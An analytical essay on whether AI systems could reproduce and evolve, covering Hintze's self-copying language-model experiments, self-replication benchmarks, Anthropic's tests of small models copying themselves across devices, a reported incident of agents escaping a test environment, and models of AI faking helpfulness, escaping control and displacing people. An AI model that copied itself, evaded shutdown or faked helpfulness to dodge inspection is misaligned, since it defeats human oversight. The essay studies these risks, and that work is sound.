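Records of descent would be valuable, but a requirement to keep them would be hard to enforce. On Hugging Face, only 67% of models had a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, and the cards tended to get shorter with each generation. Developers who loosen a licence in breach of its terms may not keep careful records. The requirement is more realistic for a few companies running powerful agents than for everyone who downloads a model.

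Rana and Singh call for thresholds, but they list prohibitions and required safeguards rather than quantities. A numerical threshold could use the reproduction number that describes computer viruses, which here would be the average number of working copies that a system produces without a person deciding to make them. An ordinary open-weight model has a reproduction number of zero, because people make every copy. An agent that reached 1 could maintain its population without human help, even if its copies never improved.

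## Language models and agents that reproduce themselves

An AI agent that copied itself onto a million machines might still not evolve, because the copies could all be identical. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, an artificial life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested whether a language model can both reproduce and evolve. He let tiny models reproduce over many generations and then tried one of his methods on a real model.

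### Copying without evolving

A program with access to a model's weights can copy the file and start a second instance. The copies are identical, so Hintze concludes that a model that reproduces this way does not evolve. Like the Slammer worm, it would pass on its faults unchanged. Variation would arise if anything altered a copy before it reproduced, and people already alter copies when they fine-tune open-weight models.

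### A program that a model learns by heart

A language model normally can't read its own weights, so it can't write them out for its offspring. Hintze used mathematician John von Neumann's solution for self-reproducing machines. The machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as text to copy into the offspring. Cells use DNA in both ways.

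In Hintze's experiments the description is a short computer program, which serves as the genome. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The surrounding software, which Hintze calls the box, gives the parent model the phrase "Let there be life!" The model responds by writing out the program.
2. The box runs the program, which creates a new model and trains it.
3. The training text is the program itself, so the child learns to write the same program when it receives the phrase.
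4. The box gives the child the phrase, and the cycle starts again.

The box treats every program alike and never inspects or repairs one. It has no network connection and stops a child from copying its parent's weights, so the child can inherit only through the text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next character and draws one at random according to those probabilities. If it has memorized the program well, it nearly always draws the right character, and its occasional errors are the mutations. Tierra and Avida, by contrast, were designed to introduce errors.

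The first program was 1,791 bytes long and trained a model with about 1.2 million weights, tiny by commercial standards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it under Hintze's supervision. He followed one line of descent for three generations and had each model produce 20 offspring, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, and none worked. One saved its child as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box couldn't find it.

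These counts give a rough error rate per byte, *u*. If errors are independent, (1 − *u*)^1,791 is the expected share of exact copies, which was 43 in 60, so

*u* ≈ −ln(43/60) / 1,791 = 0.333 / 1,791 ≈ 0.00019,

or about two errors per 10,000 bytes. With only 60 offspring, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one to three. The errors are probably not independent either, since the misspelled file name has four wrong characters in a row. The formula therefore counts slips rather than wrong characters.

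Gillings and colleagues put RNA's error rate at between one in 10,000 and one in a million per letter, so per symbol the model is slightly less accurate than the least accurate RNA. But a byte can hold as much information as four RNA letters. Per letter's worth of information, the model makes about one error in 20,000, which is within RNA's range. By either measure, its copying accuracy is much closer to an RNA virus's than to an ordinary computer's.

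The error rate limits how long the program can be. If every error is fatal and each parent has 20 offspring, a lineage can sustain itself only if, on average, at least one of the 20 is copied without error. At this error rate, the program can be up to about 16,000 bytes long. Better training would lower the error rate and raise the limit, but 16,000 bytes is only a few pages of code, far less information than a useful language model contains.

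Every error in the first program was fatal, so Hintze couldn't use it to test whether mutations are inherited. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs." All 20 of its children inherited the change, as did all 20 children of one of them. The models could therefore pass on variation, as long as it did no harm.

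Hintze also asked other models to write a program of this kind. Five of nine leading commercial models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 models he ran on his own equipment succeeded. Most models had only one conversation, so a failure is weak evidence that a model couldn't do it. Each successful model wrote a program for breeding much smaller models, not copies of itself, and these smaller models can do little except recite the program.

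### What selection improved

Hintze deliberately built a poor copier to see selection at work. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. He added 48 lines that together set the child model's size and how it trained. An error in one of these lines, or "genes", changed the settings slightly without breaking the program.

A hundred of these programs then competed, each limited to 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion to train its model and another trillion for each offspring, so it could produce 24 offspring. On average, only 1.3 of those were exact copies, barely enough to replace the parent. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 programs worked.

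Two mutations rescued the population. Each deleted a line break, which fused two genes and disabled both. The first led to a slightly larger model, and 12 of the 21 offspring of the program that carried it were exact copies. The second made the model learn faster, and 21 of 25 offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%, and all 88 working programs came from the lineage that had acquired both mutations.

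Nobody chose the winners, and Hintze rewarded no skill except reproduction, so this experiment is closer to uncontrolled selection than Avida was. However, he ran it on only one population, and both mutations undid a weakness he had built in. The experiment shows that selection can repair a language model's copying, but it is much weaker evidence that selection could make a model more capable.

An earlier version selected programs for speed of reproduction, without checking that their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. It was very fast, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

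Hintze then followed three single lines of descent, each carrying some extra content. At every step a separate program compared the offspring and kept the best, so this part was controlled breeding.

| Extra content | Did selection depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short story of 2,141 bytes | No | Shrank to 1,282 bytes in 300 steps, with many words garbled |
| 100 questions with their answers | No | 26 of the lines changed in 300 steps, and the model could then answer 84 |
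| 64 letters that control a player in a simple catching game | Yes | Rose from about chance level to a perfect score in 107 steps |

The line with the story also came to need more than 20,000 times less computation to copy, partly because it lost attention, a component that is central to modern language models but unnecessary for reciting a fixed text. If larger models evolved in the same way, they would also tend to lose any knowledge and safety training that didn't help them reproduce.

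The game player improved only because Hintze made the right part of the program vary. At the first program's error rate, only about one copy in 85 would have had a change in those 64 letters. He deliberately made the training vague about them, so that about four changed in each copy while the rest of the program stayed nearly fixed. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar stretches of DNA that mutate much faster than the rest. The model found a perfect player about as fast as an ordinary search program did, in 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

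### Weights as genes

Training a new model for every child takes a lot of computation. An older idea is to have a neural network output its own weights. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) describes such a network, named after quines, which are programs that print their own code. When the researchers gave the network a second task, they found a trade-off between its performance on that task and its ability to copy itself.

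Hintze tried a related method in which the model writes a program that copies the model's weights and changes a few at random. The child needs no training, and the weights act as genes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, again using the catching game. The ancestor got 50% of the trials right. The evolved models averaged only 57% to 60%, and none came close to a perfect score.

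Even the highest mutation rate changed only about one of the model's 10,761 weights per copy. At that rate most populations died out, because damage to the copying code built up faster than selection removed it. Most of the changes that had any effect affected the copying code rather than the game player.

Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, two stray characters had turned the rest of the mutation instruction into an inactive comment. The models then copied their weights exactly and took over because none of their children carried fatal errors. Hintze sees this as a general limit. Selection also lowers mutation rates in living things, but never to zero, whereas a language model can reach zero and stop evolving.

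That argument assumes an environment that leaves exact copies alone. On a real network, defenders who learned to recognize one unchanging copy could remove all of them, which would favour any lineage that still varied. When Hintze gave identical copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations died out instead of adapting. Populations seem unable to evolve much under his method with or without this penalty, but a method that varied only the useful parts of a model might do better.

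### The cost for a real model

Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights and is one of the smallest language models with broad knowledge. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). No program could contain all that text, so the child has to learn from text its parent writes. It trains to match the parent's predictions on a large amount of this text while also memorizing the copying program. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a program, so Hintze first trained it to recite one.

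The child learned the program well enough that most of its offspring worked once it had trained on about a billion tokens. It learned much less of what its parent knew. After two billion tokens, its lead over random guessing on a set of standard tests was about a third of its parent's. On a test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 55%, the child would score about 35%. Hintze tested only one full generation. If each later generation also kept a third, a grandchild would have a ninth of the original lead.

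This child took about three days to train on a high-end home graphics card, or two days on a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long. Hintze estimates that training on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and give a child about two-thirds of its parent's knowledge. The two-thirds figure seems optimistic, because his best-fit curve for the test scores levels off at 41% of the parent's lead, although a straight line fits them equally well. Training 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take one home graphics card about four and a half years.

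Hintze concludes that evolving a population of good copies is currently infeasible on consumer hardware. At his rental prices, 16 generations of 100 children would cost roughly $1 million, which a company could more easily afford. The loss of knowledge from parent to child is the more serious obstacle, because money alone may not fix it.

The models that take little enough compute to copy by teaching are also much smaller than those that can write the copying program. The smallest model that wrote a working copying program has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

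Hintze thinks the remaining possibility for large models is to copy the weights and then fine-tune the copy on a text that is also inherited and altered. He didn't test this. It looks like the most plausible route, since copying the weights is accurate and takes little compute, and the changes are less likely to break the model. He would call it Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution, but the two can overlap, as they do in Lo and Zhao's model.

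### Tests of larger agents

Hintze's models were built to reproduce and could do almost nothing else. Safety researchers have instead tested whether capable AI agents could reproduce if they tried. In its introduction to the subject, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes possible effects ranging from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and warns that these effects may be especially hard to reverse.

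In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the institute introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving quickly.

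The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in late 2025, showed that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

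A score on separate tasks can overstate how often an agent would complete all of them. If replication had four stages and an agent got through each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four in 0.6^4, or about 13%, of attempts. But an agent that could make ten attempts would produce 1.3 copies on average, which is enough for a population to grow. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if failures keep the agent from making many attempts, for example by alerting someone who shuts it down.

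Researchers have since reported AI agents copying themselves between computers in controlled tests. The most powerful models are still hard to copy because of their size. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights through a monitored network would probably attract attention.

Smaller models avoid some of that problem, and the most recent warning is about them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already complete many of the individual steps of self-replication, but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models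 keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They think small models that carry their own weights from device to device may be possible soon afterwards.

The word "simplified" matters because Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. The forecast also assumes that a past trend will continue. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the article contained "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) wrote in the Engadget feature *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the threat is less new than it seems.

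Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double within days and to be hard to shut down, since it would have no central point to switch off. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in about 60 days. Slammer infected most of its targets within ten minutes, so the slower pace would help defenders. By White and colleagues' threshold, if each copy took three days to make another, the population would shrink whenever owners removed copies in less than three days on average. But few people check what is running on a cheap television box, so copies there might last much longer.

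Such software would also weaken Boudry's reassuring comparison with computer viruses, because a language model can work out what to do on an unfamiliar device. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion weights got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. This flexibility is not evolution, since every copy would have the same weights and abilities.

### What copies could inherit besides weights

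Agents with identical weights can still differ, because their behavior also depends on their instructions, notes and tools. These are mostly text, which is easy to change and copy.

Anthropic tested the effect of inherited notes with Qwen3.5-9B, another small model. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, each generation read its predecessors' notes, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. This is Lamarckian inheritance. It doesn't require selection, because a single line of agents can improve by adding useful notes. Selection would begin if lines with better notes made more copies of themselves.

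In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Digital Trends recounts that the agents left notes for one another. This doesn't show that agents can reproduce, since a note doesn't create a new agent.

Some agents are distinct mostly because of the text files that define them. The AI Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a framework that lets a language model act over long periods. Text files totaling about 50 kilobytes define each agent. A 100-gigabyte set of model weights is two million times larger, so copying the text is far easier than copying a model.

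However, these agents need a language model to run, and many would presumably rent one from a company. The company could cut off every copy that used its service, much as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. An agent that could switch to an open-weight model would be harder to stop, though its behaviour might change with the model. The text would then be the replicator and the model would be part of its environment, as with the chatbot characters that users moved from one company's product to another.

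One wrong character usually broke Hintze's programs, but a misspelled word in a page of instructions rarely stops a capable model from understanding the page. So agents that inherit text have more harmless variation than his small replicators or ordinary computer viruses. Nobody has yet shown a population of such agents evolving outside a test.

### Whether AI is alive

William Haseltine, a biologist and former professor at Harvard Medical School, thinks AI has already passed these tests. In *A New Form Of Life* (2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, he defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy. He argues that AI systems have all four and are alive by any working definition drawn from biology.

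Hintze lists five families of definitions that can be used to check the claim. The table applies them to commercial models and to Hintze's own small replicators.

| Definition | What it requires | Commercial language models | Hintze's small replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Keeps itself in order by using energy | Partly: training uses energy to create order, but a stored model needs none to keep it | Partly, for the same reason |
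| Chemoton | Metabolism, a membrane and a template of information | No: they have only the information | No: they have only the information |
| Autopoietic | Produces its own parts and its own boundary | No, though models write some of the code and data that go into new models | Partly: the parent writes the program that builds the child |
| Darwinian | Sustains itself and can evolve by natural selection | No: people make the copies | Yes, if life need not be chemical |
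| Holistic | Has enough of a group of lifelike properties | Unclear | Unclear |

Hintze is more generous about the third definition, saying language models "come close" to meeting it because they already write code and data for training other models. But they don't make the chips or electricity they run on, or the files that contain them, whereas a cell makes its own membrane and most of its working parts.

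The chemoton definition, from the Hungarian biologist Tibor Gánti, is enough to refute the claim about "any" biological definition, because no AI system has the metabolism or membrane it requires. Haseltine could reasonably object that the definition is too closely tied to cells, since it would exclude viruses, which he counts as living. But he would then be choosing among biological definitions.

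His own definition is a version of the Darwinian one. He defends it well against the objection that AI depends on hardware people build, pointing out that viruses depend on cells and people depend on air and food. Hintze makes the same point, adding that people also need a mate to reproduce and can't make some of the amino acids their bodies require.

Once a virus's genes are inside a cell, their sequence directs the cell to copy them, whereas a commercial model's weights, like any other file, stay where they are until a person or a program copies them. Hintze illustrates the difference with bus schedules. Planners often improve schedules with software that imitates natural selection, so the schedules vary and the better ones survive, but a schedule cannot replicate itself. Commercial models are far more capable than bus schedules but are similar in this respect.

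Hintze's small replicators fit Haseltine's definition of life because they reproduce, vary, undergo selection and use energy. If Tierra's programs were alive, these replicators are alive in the same way. But Haseltine's essay is about different systems, the ones in the world's data centres.

The Darwinian definition also gives odd results when people use it to judge danger. Hintze's frozen populations would no longer count as alive once they stopped mutating, although they kept reproducing. An AI agent that copied itself perfectly onto a million devices would not count as alive either, but a model that can only recite 1,791 bytes of code would.

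## Machines and people drawing on the same resources

An AI system that copied itself would still need computers to run on, and computers need electricity, land and materials that people also use. For AI to out-compete humanity, the hardware would have to multiply too, and its growth would have to leave people with less than they need.

### Butler's clover

The idea that machines multiply is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. According to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he wrote a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of mechanical life, and predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are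 to people. He expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on us, but still ended the letter by calling for war against them.

Samuel Butler developed the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have destroyed their machines. One of its characters answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. Red clover cannot set seed without the bumblebee, he says, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, just as people are part of the machines' system. To the objection that a machine seldom makes another of its own kind, he replies that a butterfly does not directly produce another butterfly either, since its egg first becomes a caterpillar. He grants that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

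The clover argument is partly right, since genes also need other molecules to copy them. But the bee only carries pollen, while the clover's seed contains the instructions for a new plant and grows by itself. Nothing in a data centre grows into another one. People keep the designs, make the parts, raise the money and put up the building.

The clover also feeds the bee, so Butler's comparison describes mutualism and gives no reason to expect machines to replace people. Replacement would require machines and people to compete for something both need.

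### When one population replaces another

Ecologists describe competition with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s. For a number of people *H* and a number of machines *A*, they are

d*H*/d*t* = *r*_H *H* (1 − (*H* + *aA*)/*K*_H)

d*A*/d*t* = *r*_A *A* (1 − (*A* + *bH*)/*K*_A).

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations grow. *r*_H and *r*_A are their growth rates when nothing is scarce. *K*_H is the number of people that the world's resources could support without machines, and *K*_A is the number of machines they could support without people. The coefficient *a* is the number of people whose resources one machine uses, and *b* is the number of machines whose resources one person uses.

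Suppose machines have reached *K*_A and only a few people remain. People then dwindle if *aK*_A is greater than *K*_H. Now suppose people have reached *K*_H and there are only a few machines. The machines multiply if *bK*_H is less than *K*_A. When both inequalities hold, machines replace people from any starting point. If neither population can keep a few of the other from multiplying, they coexist, with

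*H* = (*K*_H − *aK*_A) / (1 − *ab*) and *A* = (*K*_A − *bK*_H) / (1 − *ab*).

As an invented example, suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people without machines. Each large industrial unit of machines uses resources that would support 50 million people, so *a* is 0.05 when people are measured in billions. Each billion people displaces two units, so *b* is 2. This number is small because machines could use some things of little use to people, such as sunlight on a desert.

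| Case | *K*_A | *b* | People in the end (billions) | Machine units in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest machine industry | 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 89 |
| Large machine industry | 300 | 2 | 0 | 300 |
| Large industry that people help | 300 | −2 | 0 | 300 |
| Industry that depends mostly on people | 20 | −28 | 3.8 | 125 |

The first two rows differ only in how many machines the world could support. Each machine in the second row uses no more resources and is no more hostile than those in the first, but there are enough of them to use up what people need. The replacement would be slow. If the human population can grow by at most 2% a year and machines are always as numerous as the available resources allow, the population would fall from 8 billion to 1 billion in about 135 years and to a million in about 800.

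In the last two rows *b* is negative, which means that people help machines to multiply, as they do now. In the third row people still die out, because 300 units can last without them, and that is too many for people to survive. In the fourth row, only 20 units could last without people. Fewer people then means fewer machines, which frees resources. This prevents extinction, but the human population still settles at 3.8 billion, less than half of what it would be without machines.

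The equations can't describe machines that would vanish without people, because *K*_A has to be above zero. They also keep *a* and *b* fixed, although people who saw their numbers falling would presumably change how machines use resources.

Much of today's industry has a negative *a* as well, because fertilizer factories and water pumps allow the Earth to support more people. When both numbers are negative, each side helps the other, and if the help is strong enough, both grow forever in the equations, which no real resource allows. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which reciprocity strengthens coexistence but unlimited coupling between people and AI endangers it.

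### Would machines that need people treat them well?

Butler hoped that dependent machines would be kind, but the competition equations can't test this because they leave out behaviour. Lo and Zhao (2026) tested it in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using a model in which behaviour evolves.

Each AI lineage in the model consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. A copy can spend everything it earns on making more copies, or give up a fraction *c* of its earnings to do something useful for people. In each generation there is a probability *p* that a failure, such as a fault in the shared weights or a loss of power, hits every copy in the lineage at once. People then restore helpful copies with probability *s* and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − *s*. A lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself. If *k* is its own capacity to do so, as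 a fraction of people's capacity, then selection favours lineages in which the share of helpful copies is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one.

Helping people slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times, but it gets more copies restored after a failure. Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations and helping reduces a copy's earnings by 10%. If people always recognize the helpful copies and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours 20% helpful copies. If people identify them correctly 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%. If the lineage also has a tenth of people's capacity to restore it, the share falls to about 4%. Once the lineage has about a fifth of that capacity, no helpful copies remain in the population, however accurately people identify them.

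Dependence therefore isn't enough to make machines kind. People also have to reward the helpful ones specifically, and Lo and Zhao show that this is fragile. Judging AI systems takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people have an incentive to leave the work to others. As AI multiplies, people's capacity to restore copies is also spread thinner, which weakens the insurance even if the technology never improves.

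Lo and Zhao then model the human population. They assume that helpful AI raises its growth rate, that other AI lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI can't restore itself, the human population may shrink but can't fall to zero, because a smaller population restores fewer copies. Each failure then cuts AI back further, and people recover. If AI can restore itself and grow fast enough alone, and too few copies are helpful, people in the model eventually die out.

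Between these extremes, chance affects the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, changing only the timing of the failures. In 52% of them, enough AI became helpful within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one of the runs that ended badly, an early stretch with few failures let AI multiply before the human population had grown enough to make helping worthwhile.

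The protection in the model resembles the last row of the table, where machines need people. Lo and Zhao also model how behaviour changes, but they assume AI's harm instead of deriving it from the use of land or energy. Nobody has measured the quantities in either model, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### What data centres use now

Machines and people now need some of the same resources, but the overlap is small. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy demand from AI* (2025) estimates that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. Only part of that was for AI. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' use rose 17% in 2025, while the world's use rose 3%. That brings data centres to about 485 terawatt-hours, or 1.7% of the total.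 Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reported that use at data centres built mainly for AI rose 50%.

The IEA now expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). If world electricity use keeps rising by 3% a year, data centres would account for about 3% of it in 2030. AI uses less and less electricity per task, but people are giving it more tasks and more demanding ones.

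If the growth rates for 2025 continued, data centres would use all the world's electricity in about 32 years. Nobody expects this, because prices would rise and governments would step in long before then, but it shows how soon such growth would reach a limit.

Data centres' rising share of electricity use doesn't by itself leave people worse off, because the world can generate more electricity and people who use AI benefit from it. The IEA found no consistent link between the growth of data centres and higher electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Where a grid has spare capacity and data centres pay their own costs, other customers may benefit. But if a utility has to build new lines and power stations and spreads the cost over everyone's bills, households will pay for machines they may never use. Local shortages are therefore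 a better sign of competition than total world electricity use.

### Who decides

Texas is the clearest case so far. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the main Texas grid until they had audited every project. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers must disclose their financing, owners, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. Abbott said his priorities included affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for local communities.

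Large customers in Texas had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's highest demand ever was 91 gigawatts, in July 2026, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. But the requests are a poor guide to what companies will build, because the data centres in the queue would need more than three times the capacity of all the data centres now operating worldwide, which TechRadar gives as 120 gigawatts.

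The pause left existing data centres running. It may also not cover the roughly 50 Texas counties outside the main grid, or data centres that generate all their own power, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). In August, the grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

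The contest for electricity in Texas is between groups of people, with technology companies and their customers on one side and households, farms and other businesses on the other. Investors, utilities and elected officials decide who gets it, and no AI system has a claim of its own. Some people could still lose badly, such as a farmer whose well was drained by a data centre. But his complaint would be against the data centre's owners, and he could take it to a court or a regulator.

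People could also use their control over resources to favour some AI systems over others, as buyers already do when they choose a product. Lo and Zhao calculate when this would work. In their example, helping people slows an AI system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. If inspectors cut the growth of systems they judge unhelpful by less than about 12%, unhelpful systems grow fastest. If they cut it by more than about 56%, fakers grow fastest, because inspectors penalise some helpful systems by mistake and such a severe penalty slows helpful systems more on average than faking would. More accurate inspection widens the range between these limits, where helpful systems grow fastest.

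### Why more machines are not yet offspring

The number of specialized AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020, according to IEA figures in Asianet Newsable. Bacteria multiply by reproducing, whereas servers multiply because companies order them from factories, expecting to make money. Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, largely data centres, than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas, according to Kauf (2026) in *Key questions on energy and AI*. If investors lost confidence, orders would fall at once, however many servers were already running.

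The same reasoning applies to other industries. Aluminium smelters use a great deal of electricity, and there are far more of them than there were in 1900, but nobody thinks that smelters have evolved to take power from people. Machines would reproduce in a sense that matters here if the existing ones caused new ones to appear without a person deciding to build them. To do that, they would need to carry out every step in making and maintaining their own kind:

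| Step | What machines already do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Software lays out circuits, and robots move silicon wafers around factories | Engineers build and adjust the factories and repair their equipment |
| Supplying power | Solar panels and wind turbines run for long periods without staff | Crews build power stations and lines, and repair them after storms |
| Mining and refining | Driverless trucks haul ore at some mines | Geologists look for deposits, and workers maintain the mines and refineries |
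| Keeping data centres running | Software detects faulty servers and moves their work elsewhere | Technicians replace parts and fix the cooling |
| Obtaining land and money | Software trades and fills in forms | Officials grant permits, and owners and lenders approve spending |

An industry that did 99% of this work would still run down without people if the missing 1% included an essential part. Even with people doing the work, the IEA says that shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging, the stage that joins finished chips together, are limiting how fast data centres can grow.

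If people stopped making servers and a tenth of the existing ones failed each year, about 35% would still be working after ten years and 12% after twenty. The power would probably fail much sooner. The reproduction number, a measure also used for computer viruses, is zero for the machine industry as a whole because machines make no complete replacements by themselves. Capable robots could raise it, and AI systems that design chips and run factories would reduce the need for people, but machines would have to do every step in the table to replace themselves without people.

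In Lo and Zhao's example, AI lost any evolutionary reason to help people once it could restore itself a fifth as well as people could. So a machine industry might stop responding to people's needs well before it could survive without them. The one-fifth figure comes from invented numbers, but the order of events doesn't depend on them. AI loses its reason to help at a lower level of independence whenever failures are rare compared with the burden of helping.

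### Losing influence without any replicator

People could also lose control of resources even if machines reproduce no more than they do now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. Businesses need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People also steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of their power to do so depends on being needed.

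Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to push firms and governments into relying on AI. They think people would lose influence as a result, even if no AI system rebelled or sought power, and that these losses would reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

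In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If AI triples production to 300 but the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 30, half as much as before, and data centre operators can outbid them for electricity and land. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might struggle to afford necessities in this way, even in an economy that looked prosperous.

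That outcome depends on who receives the other 270 units. If people own the companies and share the profits widely, or governments tax and redistribute them, everyone could be richer. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but think people would still lose their say over what the economy is for, because AI would make most of the decisions. Losses for most people are also not necessarily losses for humanity as a whole, since a few thousand owners could keep living very well while everybody else was priced out.

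In both their argument and the competition equations, dependence limits harm. Kulveit and colleagues apply this idea to culture as well. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, but that limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep a belief in circulation without human believers. The same loss of dependence separates the last row of the table from the row above it.

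In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such accounts treat technology as if it developed by its own logic and society only received the effects. He writes that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their account, he says, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have behaved in the past. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, and their reaction can change a technology's course or cause a crisis of its own. He expects AI's future to branch and sometimes reverse.

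Jedlička is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss feedback that protects people, including strikes, boycotts and elections, but claim that AI would weaken it. He is right that they say little about opposition that might arise because people see the danger coming. The Texas pause is a small example of such opposition. Rising demand from data centres led to complaints, and a governor who generally favours the industry stopped new connections. However, Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he allows that conflict over AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

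Loudoun County in Virginia also offers some evidence on whether money from machines makes governments stop listening to residents. It would be a likely place for this to happen, because it has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres and gets much of its tax revenue from them. Yet its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline that accompanied DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A county that already has the revenue can afford to turn away more, and Loudoun's residents still vote, work and pay taxes. The harder test will come in places where AI companies provide most of the public money and few residents do work that anyone needs.

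## Humans and AI as one evolving unit

The competition equations treat people and machines as separate populations, one of which may replace the other, but partners that depend on each other can also merge. Gillings and colleagues mentioned this possibility for people and digital information in 2016, and Rainey has since worked out in more detail what a merger would require.

### How a bacterium became part of a cell

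Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium began to live closely with another kind of microbe, an archaeon. Together they gave rise to the complex cell, and the bacterium's descendants became its mitochondria. Four features make this cell one evolutionary individual.

Mitochondria and their host cells reproduce together. Mitochondria multiply inside the cell, and when the cell divides, each daughter cell receives some of them. A mitochondrion that kills its cell therefore leaves no descendants.

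Offspring can inherit a biological partner from a parent. People get their mitochondria from their mother's egg, so a cell and mitochondria that work well together stay together in the next generation. Partners can also be inherited together without one living inside the other. According to *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, selection may favour a pair of microbes over free-living ones once offspring inherit both partners more often than expected by chance.

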